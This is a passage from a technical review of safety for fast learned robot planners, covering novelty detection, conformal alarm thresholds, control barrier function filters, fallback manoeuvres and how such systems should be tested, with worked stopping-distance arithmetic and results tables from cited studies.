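
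The argument also applies to epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as the planner trains on more familiar data, even for inputs unlike any of those data. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, more training data made detection worse. This objection doesn't apply to N_eff, because extra hallway examples don't raise the count in a forest if hallways and forests have different features.

Density models have a different problem. They estimate how probable an input is among familiar inputs, but deciding whether it is unfamiliar also requires its probability among unfamiliar ones. Suppose familiar numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar numbers follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers scores novelty by distance from 0 and has an AUROC of 0.86. A bad model centred far to the left scores larger numbers as more novel and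 has an AUROC of 0.92, but only because the unfamiliar numbers happen to be on the right.

Faulty tests may explain part of the detectors' poor record. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) traced an AUROC of 0.326 to a benchmark that labelled office memos as unfamiliar even though the model had trained on them. Removing the memos from the training data and retraining the model raised the AUROC to 0.911. But even in the corrected tests, a classifier trained on labelled examples of the unfamiliar class recognised that class better than any detector that lacked such examples, which fits Li and colleagues' argument.

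Another reply, suggested by Guérin and colleagues' position, is that a robot only needs to know whether its planner is about to fail, not whether an input comes from a different distribution. This makes some missed detections harmless, but the planner can still fail in a place whose features look familiar. Li and colleagues also concede that pre-training on many classes generally helps. Most of their evidence comes from image classifiers, so the error rates they report don't transfer directly to collision models. Their argument still shows that a good score on one set of unfamiliar inputs is weak evidence of a good score on the next.

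### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Conformal prediction can set an alarm threshold without assuming how the novelty scores are distributed. Suppose a robot completes ten successful runs. An engineer records the highest novelty score in each run and sets the threshold at the largest of the ten. If an eleventh successful run comes from the same source as the first ten, each of the eleven is equally likely to have the highest score. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent.

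For n runs and a permitted false-alarm rate δ, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up. A rate of 5 per cent requires at least 19 runs, and a rate of 1 per cent at least 99. With fewer runs, k exceeds n, so there is no usable threshold.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in FIPER, a monitor for robots that learn by imitation to do tasks such as stacking blocks. FIPER combines two scores. The first measures novelty using a network trained on familiar observations to copy the outputs of a fixed random network, since the copy becomes inaccurate on unfamiliar observations. The second measures how scattered a large sample of possible action sequences is, while allowing for several distinct good options, such as passing an obstacle on either side. FIPER adds up each score over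 a short period and raises an alarm only if both totals are too high.

Römer and colleagues compared three kinds of threshold across five tasks, including versions with altered objects or starting positions. They calibrated the thresholds on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.

| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes without a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
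| Both scores high | Conformal band that varies over time | 72% | 84% |
| Both scores high | Conformal constant | 59% | 87% |
| Both scores high | Simpler threshold that varies over time | 91% | 65% |
| Either score high | Conformal constant | 93% | 43% |

Of the three versions of FIPER that require both scores, the one with the simpler threshold caught the most failures. Its balanced accuracy was 78 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the best rival. However, the guarantee on false alarms doesn't apply to that threshold. It does apply to the conformal band, but FIPER missed 28 per cent of failures when it used that band.

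Requiring both scores to be high reduces false alarms, but it can also make FIPER miss failures. When a planner is confident but wrong in an unfamiliar place, only the novelty score rises, so FIPER raises no alarm. The 2014 collision model could fail in this way because its predictions became more certain far from its data. Römer and colleagues suggest raising the alarm when either score is high if a failure could injure someone.

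### Measuring performance instead of novelty

Farid and colleagues start with the kind of guarantee that Majumdar and colleagues compute, an upper bound on the robot's average cost in familiar environments, where the cost of a run lies between 0 and 1. The robot then tries n new environments. If its average cost exceeds the bound by τ, the probability of a result at least that bad in environments no harder than the training ones is at most

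exp(−2nτ²).

For a robot arm that had learned to lift mugs, training gave an upper bound of 10 per cent on the failure rate. If the arm then fails with every bowl, τ, the amount by which the failure rate exceeds the bound, is 0.9, and two bowls are enough to bring the probability below 5 per cent. If it fails with half of them, τ is 0.4 and it takes ten bowls. Both calculations assume that the training bound holds, which it does with 99 per cent confidence in the tests. In the experiments, the detector needed four bowls in simulation and three with the real arm.

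A second version of the test can return "familiar", "unfamiliar" or "unknown", and limits the rates of both false alarms (familiar places judged unfamiliar) and misses (unfamiliar places judged familiar). When safety matters more than speed, a designer can set a high limit for false alarms and a low one for misses, and use the fallback for "unknown" as well as "unfamiliar".

The drawback is that the robot has to perform badly before the test can react. Farid and colleagues measured the drone's performance by near misses, so it didn't have to crash. Even so, ten real flights through narrower gaps were not enough for a verdict at the 95 per cent level. They suggest using predicted performance in future, but the detector would then depend again on a model that may be wrong in a new place.

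### Why no guarantee covers every place

Conformal calibration limits false alarms on successful runs from the same source as the calibration runs. It doesn't limit missed failures, because that would require examples of failures similar to those still to come. Farid and colleagues' test does limit missed detections, but only for the source that supplied the new environments. For example, ten rooms in a building can provide evidence about similar rooms there, but not about the building's loading bay.

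More data can't remove this restriction. Any detector that sometimes lets a robot drive fast accepts the readings from some places, and someone could build another place that produces exactly the same readings but has a sheet of glass across the path. The detector receives the same input in both places, so it can't raise an alarm in only one of them. A detector that always raised an alarm would never miss the dangerous place, but the robot would then be as slow as the baseline planner everywhere and might still hit the glass.

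Every guarantee needs an assumption about which places the robot will enter. An engineer can make that assumption more plausible by surveying a building for glass and stairs, adding sensors, or restricting where the robot may go, but can't establish it from the training data alone.

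## Is the cautious manoeuvre itself safe?

Even a perfect alarm can come too late, because a fast robot may already be unable to stop within the space it has seen.

### An alarm at 8 m/s

Suppose a car is travelling at 8 m/s with 5 metres of clear floor ahead when its novelty detector raises an alarm. With the braking rate of 5 m/s² and the tenth-of-a-second delay used earlier, it needs 7.2 metres to stop. It covers 0.8 metres before the brakes act, which leaves 4.2 metres for braking, so it crosses the frontier at

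√(8² − 2 × 5 × 4.2) ≈ 4.7 m/s.

| Clear space at the alarm (m) | Speed at the frontier (m/s) |
|---|---|
| 7.2 | 0 |
| 6 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 6.5 |

To stop in time from 8 m/s, the car would have had to start braking 2.2 metres, or just over a quarter of a second, sooner. At ten images a second, a detector that waits for three novel images in a row uses up most of that time.

Steering can sometimes avoid a collision when braking can't. If the tyres can also accelerate the car sideways at 5 m/s², it can move about 70 centimetres to one side before it reaches the frontier. That is enough to miss a post but not a wall, and the car can't detect which side is free beyond the frontier.

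### Keeping a way out

The safest remedy is to have an exit ready before any alarm. Two high-speed planners do this with a backup trajectory: FASTER, from 2019, and SUPER, which flew the drone that Ren and colleagues took past 20 m/s. The method has four steps:

1. The planner computes a fast trajectory towards the goal, which may run into unknown space.
2. It computes a backup trajectory that branches off before the frontier and comes to rest in known free space.
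3. The robot follows the fast trajectory only as far as the branching point.
4. On the way there, the planner uses new readings to look for another such pair. If it finds one, the robot keeps its speed. Otherwise the robot takes the backup.

For example, if a drone is flying at 6 m/s with the frontier 10 metres ahead and can brake at 5 m/s², it needs 3.6 metres to stop. The branching point can therefore be up to 6.4 metres away, which the drone covers in about 1.1 seconds. If it replans every tenth of a second, it has about ten chances to find a new pair before it has to brake.

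The robot doesn't slow down in advance for a stop it will probably never make, but it still obeys the stopping rule, so at a blind corner it has to brake much as the 2015 baseline planner does. This may not lengthen the trip much, since the planner that Janson and colleagues simulated matched the 2015 learned planner's travel time while always being able to stop.

A backup trajectory is useful only if the robot can still follow it after a failure. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) considers a delivery drone that detects obstacles with a neural network. If the drone lands as a fallback when the network becomes unreliable, it may come down in trees or on a road.

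The method requires a recovery set, made up of states where the robot can stay safe indefinitely without the network, using only the sensors that still work. A drone that has landed in a field is in such a state, because it needs no obstacle detector to avoid a mid-air collision.

The controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans a limited number of steps ahead and solves a new optimisation problem at each step. It plans two sequences of commands. The first carries out the task using the network's estimates. The second uses only the dependable sensors and must bring the drone to the recovery set within a fixed number of steps. If the task commands would take the drone out of reach of the recovery set, the controller changes them just enough to prevent that.

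This restricts the drone even when nothing is wrong. If it flies at 5 m/s and has at most 10 seconds to reach a field after a failure, it must always stay within 50 metres of one, which may rule out the shortest route across a town.

The designer also has to choose how much error in the network's estimates the controller should tolerate. A higher limit makes the robot more cautious all the time, while a lower one triggers the fallback more often.

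Sinha and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway using camera images. Its network had trained on clear mornings. When rain began, the network's estimates degraded at once, and the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs with an ordinary controller. They report that their controller kept the aircraft safe with few false alarms. They set the alarm using conformal prediction, which required some examples of the new conditions. The guarantee therefore covers changes that someone has anticipated, such as rain, and assumes that the remaining sensors are accurate.

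### Checking every command

A safety filter doesn't have to wait for an alarm, because it checks every command before the robot carries it out. Many filters use a control barrier function (CBF). This is a function h of the robot's state that is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter accepts a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The margin h may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. If a command breaks the condition, the filter substitutes the closest command that satisfies it.

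For a slow robot that can change its speed almost at once, h can be the distance to a wall. If α is 0.75 per second, the robot may approach the wall at up to 1.5 m/s from 2 metres away, 0.75 m/s from 1 metre and 0.075 m/s from 10 centimetres.

The same choice fails for a fast car. With α at 1, the filter would allow 8 m/s at a distance of 8 metres and then require braking at 8 m/s², but the car can brake at only 5 m/s². For a fast robot, a better choice is h = d − v²/(2a), the clear distance minus the braking distance, which builds the stopping rule into the filter. This margin stays constant under full braking, so the car always has at least one acceptable command.

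*Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models* (Compton, Olkin and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot walking at up to 1 m/s. A learned policy chose the robot's velocity five times a second. The filter sorted the lidar readings into a grid of 5-centimetre cells, enlarged the obstacles by the robot's radius and computed h over the remaining free space. It treated all occupied cells alike, so it didn't need a novelty detector to handle unfamiliar shapes.

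In each of three settings, the robot ran ten trials with the filter and ten without it, using the same ten pairs of start and goal positions. It reached the goal every time.

| Obstacles | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Average time without filter | Average time with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid shapes like those in training | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5.9 s | 6.7 s |
| Ladders with cardboard tubes sticking out | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7.5 s | 11.0 s |
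| Thin tubes hanging at head height | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5.5 s | 6.9 s |

The filter did better in all six pairs of trials where the results differed. Luck alone would produce that about one time in 64, so the improvement is probably real. But although there were no collisions in 20 runs among unfamiliar obstacles, the collision rate there could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

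The filter also can't account for obstacles that the lidar fails to detect. In one of their longer runs, Compton and colleagues covered a glass door and window with a cardboard sheet because the robot might otherwise have tried to walk through them.

Some robots use a neural network to estimate the distance to an obstacle, and its estimates may be inaccurate for unfamiliar objects. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) makes the filter allow for larger errors as the network's uncertainty grows. The method divides each of the network's errors on familiar data by its uncertainty at the time, then keeps the largest ratio after removing outliers. While the robot is running, the method multiplies that ratio by the current uncertainty to get an error margin. If the ratio is 2, an uncertainty of 10 centimetres gives a margin of 20 centimetres.

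The network was trained to locate small round obstacles for a simulated car, then tested on much larger squares, triangles and stars. The car drove 1,000 times with each filter.

| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for error | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Margin based on SCOD, which scores the uncertainty of a single network | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Margin based on an ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

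The ensemble detected novelty better than SCOD, with an AUROC of 0.997 compared with 0.956. But its uncertainty rose so steeply on the new shapes that the car got stuck in two thirds of the runs with the ensemble. The two versions were equal on collisions, so a designer who looked only at collisions would miss this problem.

The SCOD version's success is hard to turn into a guarantee. Its margin covered the network's true distance error only 21 per cent of the time, so the car often avoided a collision even though the margin was too small. The success rate also depended on which outliers Yun and Azizan removed, falling from 96 to 28 per cent when they kept nearly all of them.

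They also simulated a four-legged robot that had to avoid a cube in fog after training on a sphere in clear conditions. It collided in 97 of 100 runs without the margin and in none with it. The robot had no goal to reach, so this test doesn't measure how often the filter would keep it from doing its job. In both experiments, the filter also assumed that the robot could change its speed instantly, so neither addressed the problem of the car at 8 m/s.

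### More than one escape

Braking may be the wrong exit even when the robot has noticed the danger. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, describe a filter that compares several escape manoeuvres at every update:

1. It simulates each manoeuvre in its library, such as braking or changing lanes, over the next few seconds.
2. It discards those that would hit an obstacle or break another safety constraint.
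3. From the rest, it picks the manoeuvre whose safety condition leaves the widest range of commands open.
4. It changes the planner's command as little as possible to satisfy that condition.

The filter passes on the planner's command unchanged as long as the escape would still be possible afterwards, so the robot doesn't necessarily carry out the escape.

In one simulation, a car drove at 10 m/s on a three-lane road with a patch of black ice near one or two obstacles. The ice cut friction to a quarter of its normal value, and the car had no information about the ice until reaching it. Four filters that relied on braking alone failed in 62 to 78 per cent of 100 trials. When their only escape was a single lane change, the same four filters failed in 14 to 82 per cent, depending on the filter and the direction of the lane change. Kim and colleagues' filter had no failures.

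An older type of filter also had no failures with the same library, but it took an average of 494 milliseconds per decision, compared with 6 milliseconds for the new one. A real car at 10 m/s would travel almost 5 metres in 494 milliseconds.

The test makes braking look somewhat worse than it should because the simulated car brakes only with its rear wheels. At a quarter of normal grip, a car with brakes on all four wheels needs about 20 metres to stop from 10 m/s, while a car that brakes only with its rear wheels needs about 40 metres if those wheels carry half the weight.

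A larger library of escape manoeuvres can help. In a simulated warehouse with 45 moving obstacles, a drone failed in 8 of 100 trials when it could escape in four directions, and in none when it could escape in 64. The average computing time rose only from 13 to 23 milliseconds.

The filter looks ahead for only a limited time, so a manoeuvre that is safe for three seconds may leave the robot with no safe way to continue. Kim and colleagues guarantee lasting safety only if every manoeuvre ends in a region where the robot can stay safe, and if neither the obstacles nor the way the robot moves changes unexpectedly. If no manoeuvre passes the check, the filter uses the one with the largest remaining margin, which may still be unsafe.

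### When stopping is the hazard

The stopping rule treats a robot at rest as safe, which is true only if nothing is about to hit it. Kim and colleagues simulated a hospital robot with a top speed of 2.85 m/s that meets stretchers moving at 3 m/s and filling the width of a corridor. The robot can't pass or outrun the stretchers, and if it stops, it blocks them during an emergency.

The robot's best option is to wait in a side room until the stretchers have passed. One filter added a fallback manoeuvre for each nearby room whose doorway the robot could sense and reach, and with it the robot reached its goal in 86 of 100 trials. The best filter with a single fallback, which was to retrace the robot's route, succeeded in 14.

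An escape also has to begin early enough. A version of the filter that had the same manoeuvres but always made the smallest change to the planner's command succeeded only once. It tended to keep the robot on its route until the stretchers were too close.

A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, because it needs airspeed to stay up. It can circle instead, if it has room. At 20 m/s, with a sideways acceleration equal to gravity, the circle has a radius v²/a of about 41 metres, so the aircraft needs clear air more than 80 metres across. It also needs a place to land before its fuel or battery runs out.

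In traffic, the best response often depends on what someone else is about to do. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car on a motorway that may cut in. A reactive planner continues as normal until the other car moves across, then makes a conservative stop. A proactive planner keeps to a path from which it can still respond to either outcome, and chooses its response later. The reactive planner is simpler, but it may leave too little room, as in the example of the late alarm. The review also found that researchers often have formal guarantees for physical hazards, but rely heavily on tests for situations unlike the training data.

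A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed that a second cautious manoeuvre can undo a correct first one. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Pulling over is often sensible after a minor collision, but the car's software had not detected that she was underneath. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

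### Turning back or asking for help

A robot moving at walking pace has gentler fallback options. *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) retrains a navigation network so that its internal features follow a standard bell curve on familiar images. Features far from that curve trigger an alarm, and a second calculation finds which part of the image caused the alarm.

If the unfamiliar part is on the left or right, the robot turns the other way. Otherwise it backtracks by replaying its recent commands in reverse. After a set number of failed attempts, it stops and asks a person for help.

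Wang and colleagues tested this on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, with 20 trials for each kind of problem. For comparison, they ran a version that detected problems the same way but chose its response at random.

| Problem | Correct outcome | Success with InFeR | Success with random responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images go black | Ask for help | 100% | 100% |
| Dead end | Ask for help | 95% | 75% |
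| Blocked path with a way round nearby | Recover | 75% | 55% |
| Moving obstacle appears at close range | Recover | 85% | 55% |

With moving obstacles, both versions missed the problem in 2 of the 20 trials. In the other 18, the robot recovered 17 times with InFeR and 11 times with random responses. If locating the problem did not help, a gap that large in InFeR's favour would occur about 2 per cent of the time. The robot also completed a 300-metre route through a plaza and a park without human help.

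Backtracking assumes that the path behind the robot is still clear. Spot's cameras covered 140 degrees, so if they faced forwards, the robot couldn't have seen a person who had stepped behind it. A car at 8 m/s would also have to stop before it could reverse, so backtracking doesn't solve late alarms.

A fallback that relies on remote help can work for one car but fail when a whole fleet meets the same unfamiliar situation, because staff may not be able to answer every request in time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and driverless Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. The outage caused so many requests at once that some answers came late.

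### Letting a language model choose

None of these fallbacks takes account of what an unfamiliar object is. A drone may be able to land on a pad that is unsafe because it is covered in burning debris. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a language model to assess whether a new situation is dangerous and to choose a recovery plan.

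The main obstacle is delay. In the AESOP system, a fast detector runs 20 times a second on the robot's own computer. This is reportedly 357 times as fast as querying GPT-4 over the internet, which implies that each GPT-4 query takes about 18 seconds. A car at 8 m/s would travel more than 140 metres in that time.

AESOP divides the work into three parts:

1. The fast detector turns a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It raises an alarm if the list is unlike those from earlier safe runs.
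2. The language model then decides whether the robot can continue or should switch to one of several recovery plans, such as landing in a nearby field.
3. Until the answer arrives, the controller keeps the original task and all the recovery plans feasible, for as long as the model could take to reply.

A wrong answer can thus send the drone to a poor landing site, but not to one it can't reach. However, a slow model restricts the drone's movement, because the drone has to stay within reach of every option while it waits for an answer.

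In Sinha and colleagues' tests, the fast detector recognised anomalies better than GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, even when the detector used a language model with only about 120 million parameters. This supports using a small model to detect anomalies, but doesn't show that the large model chooses the right recovery.

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that does its slow reasoning before the alarm. An engineer first writes a general strategy, such as landing on an empty flat roof. During normal flight, a model that processes images and text takes about 6 seconds to find suitable places in the camera's view. Another model takes 4 to 16 seconds to list possible dangers, such as high temperature or nearby people. The drone stores the results and updates them from time to time.

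When the alarm goes off, FORTRESS compares descriptions of the surroundings with the list of dangers, which takes about a hundredth of a second. It then plans a path that avoids the dangerous areas and ends at one of the stored places.

In a simulated city, FORTRESS found a safe plan for landing on a roof in more than 90 per cent of trials. It failed when every roof had something dangerous on it. A planner based on AESOP, which avoided physical obstacles but not other dangers, chose paths close to a fire engine or a rooftop party.

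The result depends on how well the system detects danger. Ganai and colleagues tested this with data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction. With the best embedding model, the system detected 82 per cent of the dangerous scenes and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the safe ones. With another model, which had done well on invented descriptions of road scenes, it missed almost half of the dangerous ones.

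Planning the path took another 1.3 seconds on average on the drone's hardware. A drone can hover for that long, but a car at 8 m/s would travel about 10 metres. That is farther than it needs to stop, so it would have to start braking before the path was ready.

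## How do recent high-speed systems fare, and what should a test measure?

Three studies from 2026 tested learned planners with a safety filter or fallback attached, one on simulated racing cars and two on drones. What they didn't measure matters as much as their results, because a low crash count doesn't show whether a fallback detected an unfamiliar place or just happened to be cautious at the right moment.

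### A filter with adjustable strictness

A safety filter keeps a robot safe only while its assumptions hold, such as those about tyre grip. Designers usually fix the filter's strictness in advance. In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, Borquez and Fisac (2026) instead use a confidence score to adjust the strictness while the car drives.

The method needs a family of filters, ordered from permissive to strict. For any proposal from the learned planner, a stricter filter must leave at least as much safety margin as a more permissive one. Every filter must also keep the car safe while the assumptions hold. When a car approaches an obstacle, for example, a stricter filter brakes sooner or harder. The confidence score runs from 0 to 1, and a lower score selects a stricter filter.

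In their experiments, the filter calculates the clearance h that the car would keep along the best of three escape manoeuvres: braking with the wheels straight, turned fully left or turned fully right. It accepts an action only if

h at the next step ≥ (1 − γ) × h now.

The setting γ is 0.08 at no confidence and 0.55 at full confidence, so the filter lets the clearance shrink by at most 8 per cent per step in the first case and 55 per cent in the second. If the car starts with 1 metre of clearance and uses up as much as the filter allows, it has 66 centimetres left after five steps at no confidence and 2 centimetres at full confidence.

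Borquez and Fisac predict that the adjustable filter will be as fast as its most permissive setting where the filter's assumptions hold, and as safe as its strictest setting where they fail. This requires that the learned planner is more likely to act unsafely when confidence is low, and that confidence is low wherever the assumptions fail.

Borquez and Fisac tested the filter in a simulator for F1TENTH, a racing series for one-tenth-scale cars. The learned planner steered using lidar scans and was trained on five tracks with gentle left-hand corners. The three test tracks had sharper corners, including right turns. The confidence score came from an autoencoder's reconstruction error, as in Richter and Roy's 2017 switch. For half of the laps, Borquez and Fisac cut the friction coefficient from 1.05 to 0.6 without giving the filter the new value. If friction alone limits braking, this lengthens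 the braking distance by 75 per cent.

Each filter drove 60 laps at each level of grip. The lap times are averages for completed laps.

| Filter | Crashes, normal grip | Lap time, normal grip | Crashes, low grip | Lap time, low grip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | – |
| Strict (γ = 0.08) | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Permissive (γ = 0.55) | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Adjusted by confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

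At normal grip, there were no crashes with any filter setting. At low grip, laps with the permissive filter ended in 10 crashes and 2 timeouts, while all 60 laps with the adjustable filter were completed. If the two filters were equally safe and laps were independent, there would be about a 1 in 1,500 chance of all ten crashes happening with the permissive filter. The adjustable filter was also faster than the strict one, by 1.2 seconds a lap (about 4 per cent) at normal grip and 0.5 seconds (about 2 per cent) at low grip.

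The autoencoder could not sense grip from lidar scans. Confidence fell at the sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and low grip was also most dangerous there. The filter stayed permissive on the gentle corners, and the car still got round them. On ice, a gentle corner might be dangerous too, but its familiar shape would keep confidence high. The experiment shows that adjusting the filter works when the unfamiliar places are also the dangerous ones, which was the case here because of how the tracks were laid out.

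### A fallback that missed every traced crash

*Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) describes a drone that flies through simulated forests using colour and depth images. An encoder reduces each image to 256 numbers, and an ensemble of five small networks predicts what those numbers will be a tenth of a second later. The drone slows as the five predictions diverge and brakes to a hover if their disagreement exceeds a threshold. Lee set the threshold using 360 flights by an expert program, aiming for about one false alarm in 20 minutes.

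Lee then traced 36 missions in which the drone had this fallback and a speed limit based on the distances its depth camera measured, but not the separate filter Lee added later. The drone crashed in 27 of them, and the braking fallback was not active in the last second before any of those crashes. The median speed at the crash was 0.95 m/s. The simulated drone needs roughly 0.8 metres to stop from that speed, allowing for its slow response to commands, and it covers 0.95 metres in a second, so one second's warning would often have been enough. Zero detections in 27 crashes means, at 95 per cent confidence, that the trigger would catch at most about 10 per cent of crashes like these.

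One possible cause is that the five networks share an encoder. As Lee points out, if the encoder gives an unfamiliar image a code similar to those of familiar images, the networks will agree.

But the test forests were similar to the training forests, so many of the crashes may have had nothing to do with novelty. The learned planner had wrongly learned to repeat its last command. On recorded expert flights, swapping in the last command from another moment changed its output by 0.96 m/s, while swapping in another image changed it by at most 0.02 m/s. The five networks predict what the camera will see next, so they can all agree, correctly, that a tree trunk is about to fill the view, even though flying towards it isn't safe.

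The result is therefore strong evidence against relying on this trigger to catch a planner's ordinary mistakes. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar places, because Lee has not yet run the planned tests with wind and new visual conditions.

Over 180 missions with the same planner and without the added filter, the fallback started an average of 0.77 times per mission, so it was not simply too hard to set off. At the target rate, a mission of median length (39 seconds) would have about 0.03 false alarms. The fallback started more than 20 times as often as that. A likely reason is that the learned planner flies differently from the expert whose flights were used to set the threshold.

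The filter that Lee added has no learned parts. It stores obstacles that the depth camera detected in the last 15 seconds, limits the drone's speed towards them, and slows any motion in a direction the camera can't see. On the 180 missions, it raised the success rate from 21 to 52 per cent and cut crashes from 72 to 22 per cent, but the share of missions that ran out of time rose from 3 to 23 per cent. The drone averaged only about 1.2 m/s, so these figures are weak evidence about fast flight.

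This filter could also cause crashes. In a 36-mission trial of its first version, 10 of the 11 crashes happened while the filter was flying the drone, and most of the collisions were with obstacles beside or behind the camera. After Lee revised the filter, 7 of the 9 crashes still happened while it was flying the drone. A test should therefore record which component was in control at each crash.

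### From 3 to 9 m/s

*High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested a much faster drone. Its learned planner turns depth images into flight commands, and a filter based on a control barrier function changes the commanded acceleration only as much as needed to keep the drone clear of the nearest detected obstacle. The system has no novelty detector, so the filter applies the same rule everywhere.

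The drone flew with and without the filter in eight simulated scenes that it had not trained in, with 50 trials per scene at each target speed.

| Target speed | Success without filter | Success with filter | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 84.5% | 88.75% | 27% |
| 5 m/s | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 m/s | 52.25% | 75% | 48% |
| 9 m/s | 37.25% | 47.5% | 16% |

The filter helped at every speed and changed the drone's average speed by less than 4 per cent. It intervened in 13 per cent of control steps. But at 9 m/s, more than half of the trials still failed. Cameras typically detect obstacles at about 5 metres. With the illustrative braking rate and delay used earlier, a robot needs 3 metres to stop from 5 m/s but 9 metres from 9 m/s, so at the higher speed the drone often has to swerve. The filter's guarantee covers only obstacles that the drone has detected, and holds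 only if the motors can deliver the acceleration that the filter requires.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the complete system with four other planners in 16 unseen scenes, with 160 trials at each speed. One of these, Ego-Planner, is a classical planner that maps obstacles and calculates a path around them, and the other three are learned.

| Planner | 3 m/s | 5 m/s | 7 m/s | 9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
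| Ego-Planner (classical) | 71% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| NavRL | 43% | 5% | 3% | 0% |
| YOPO | 27% | 21% | 11% | 7% |
| DiffPhys | 71% | 56% | 58% | 51% |
| Learned planner with filter | 97% | 96% | 74% | 57% |

Ego-Planner, a classical planner, succeeded in 1 of 160 trials at 5 m/s. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the time it takes to update its map and plan again. Because the speed was imposed, the comparison doesn't measure how a planner would do if it slowed down whenever it could not stop within the space it had seen.

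A test should also report the speed a robot reaches, because its target speed can be misleading. DiffPhys never flew much faster than 3 m/s, even when its target was 9 m/s, while the filtered planner averaged 7.6 m/s in its successful trials at that target. Their success rates there, 51 and 57 per cent, are close enough for the gap to be chance, but the filtered planner flew more than twice as fast.

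The real drone succeeded in 37 of 40 indoor trials at a target of 7 m/s. Outdoors, it averaged 7 m/s over more than 35 metres of forest. Moving obstacles, which were absent from its training, were harder: in simulation, it succeeded in 64 of 100 trials among dense moving obstacles, and most failures involved an obstacle that approached from outside the camera's view. The real drone passed all ten tests with an obstacle moving at 0.5 m/s.

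### Speed and safety at one setting

A fallback must let the robot drive fast in familiar places and protect it in unfamiliar ones, without anyone changing its settings in between. A test should therefore report both speed and crashes for the same settings. Otherwise a designer could quote the permissive filter's 30.4-second laps at normal grip and the strict filter's crash-free record at low grip, although neither filter achieved both. Borquez and Fisac tested one setting in both conditions, but the main speed and forest results for the 2015 planner used different collision penalties.

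The test also needs a planner that is always cautious. In the racing experiment, this was the strict filter, which never crashed, so the only reason to add a novelty detector is to save 4 per cent of the lap time. The 2015 learned planner offered a larger saving in the cluttered laboratory, where its baseline took twice as long. The cautious planner should be a good one, such as Janson and colleagues' planner, which positions the robot to see farther round corners.

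The same applies to tests of alarms. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a monitor to predict when a self-driving planner's path would lead to a collision, and had the car brake to a standstill when the predicted risk was high. This cut the collision rate in simulation from 63.9 to 23.7 per cent. However, the scenarios were all designed to be dangerous, so a car that braked at the start of each might also have done well. Comparing the two cars, and measuring how often each stops needlessly on ordinary roads, would show how much the monitor contributes.

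### Missed alarms and false alarms

The balance between missed dangers and false alarms depends on how common danger is. In the simulated scenarios, Xiong and colleagues' monitor could catch half of the collisions with 95 per cent of its alarms correct. About half of the samples in that test were dangerous, which implies that it flagged 2.7 per cent of the safe ones. If only 1 sample in 1,000 were dangerous and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, about 98 per cent of its alarms would be false. A test should therefore report the share of dangerous samples missed and the share of safe samples flagged, along with the share of all samples that were dangerous.

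The acceptable number of false alarms depends on their consequences. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied this with simulated robot arms that stop and start again after an alarm. Even a detector that spotted every failure immediately could acceptably interrupt only 2.0 to 3.3 per cent of the runs that would have succeeded. The limit is this low because a failed run requires a reset and another attempt even when the detector spots it. An early alarm therefore saves only the time left in the failed run, whereas a false alarm adds a reset and another attempt.

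A fast car can tolerate far more false alarms. Suppose 1 corner in 1,000 would cause a crash as bad as losing 1,000 seconds of driving time. A detector that prevents every crash then saves an average of 1 second per corner. If a needless stop takes 2 seconds, the detector is still worth having when it raises a false alarm at nearly half of the safe corners.

### Warning time against stopping time

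An alarm is useful only if the robot can still act on it. Dividing the stopping distance, vt + v²/(2a), by the speed v gives the minimum warning that a robot needs before it would reach the obstacle:

warning time = t + v/(2a).

With t at a tenth of a second and a at 5 m/s², as before, this gives:

| Speed (m/s) | Warning needed (s) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 2.1 |

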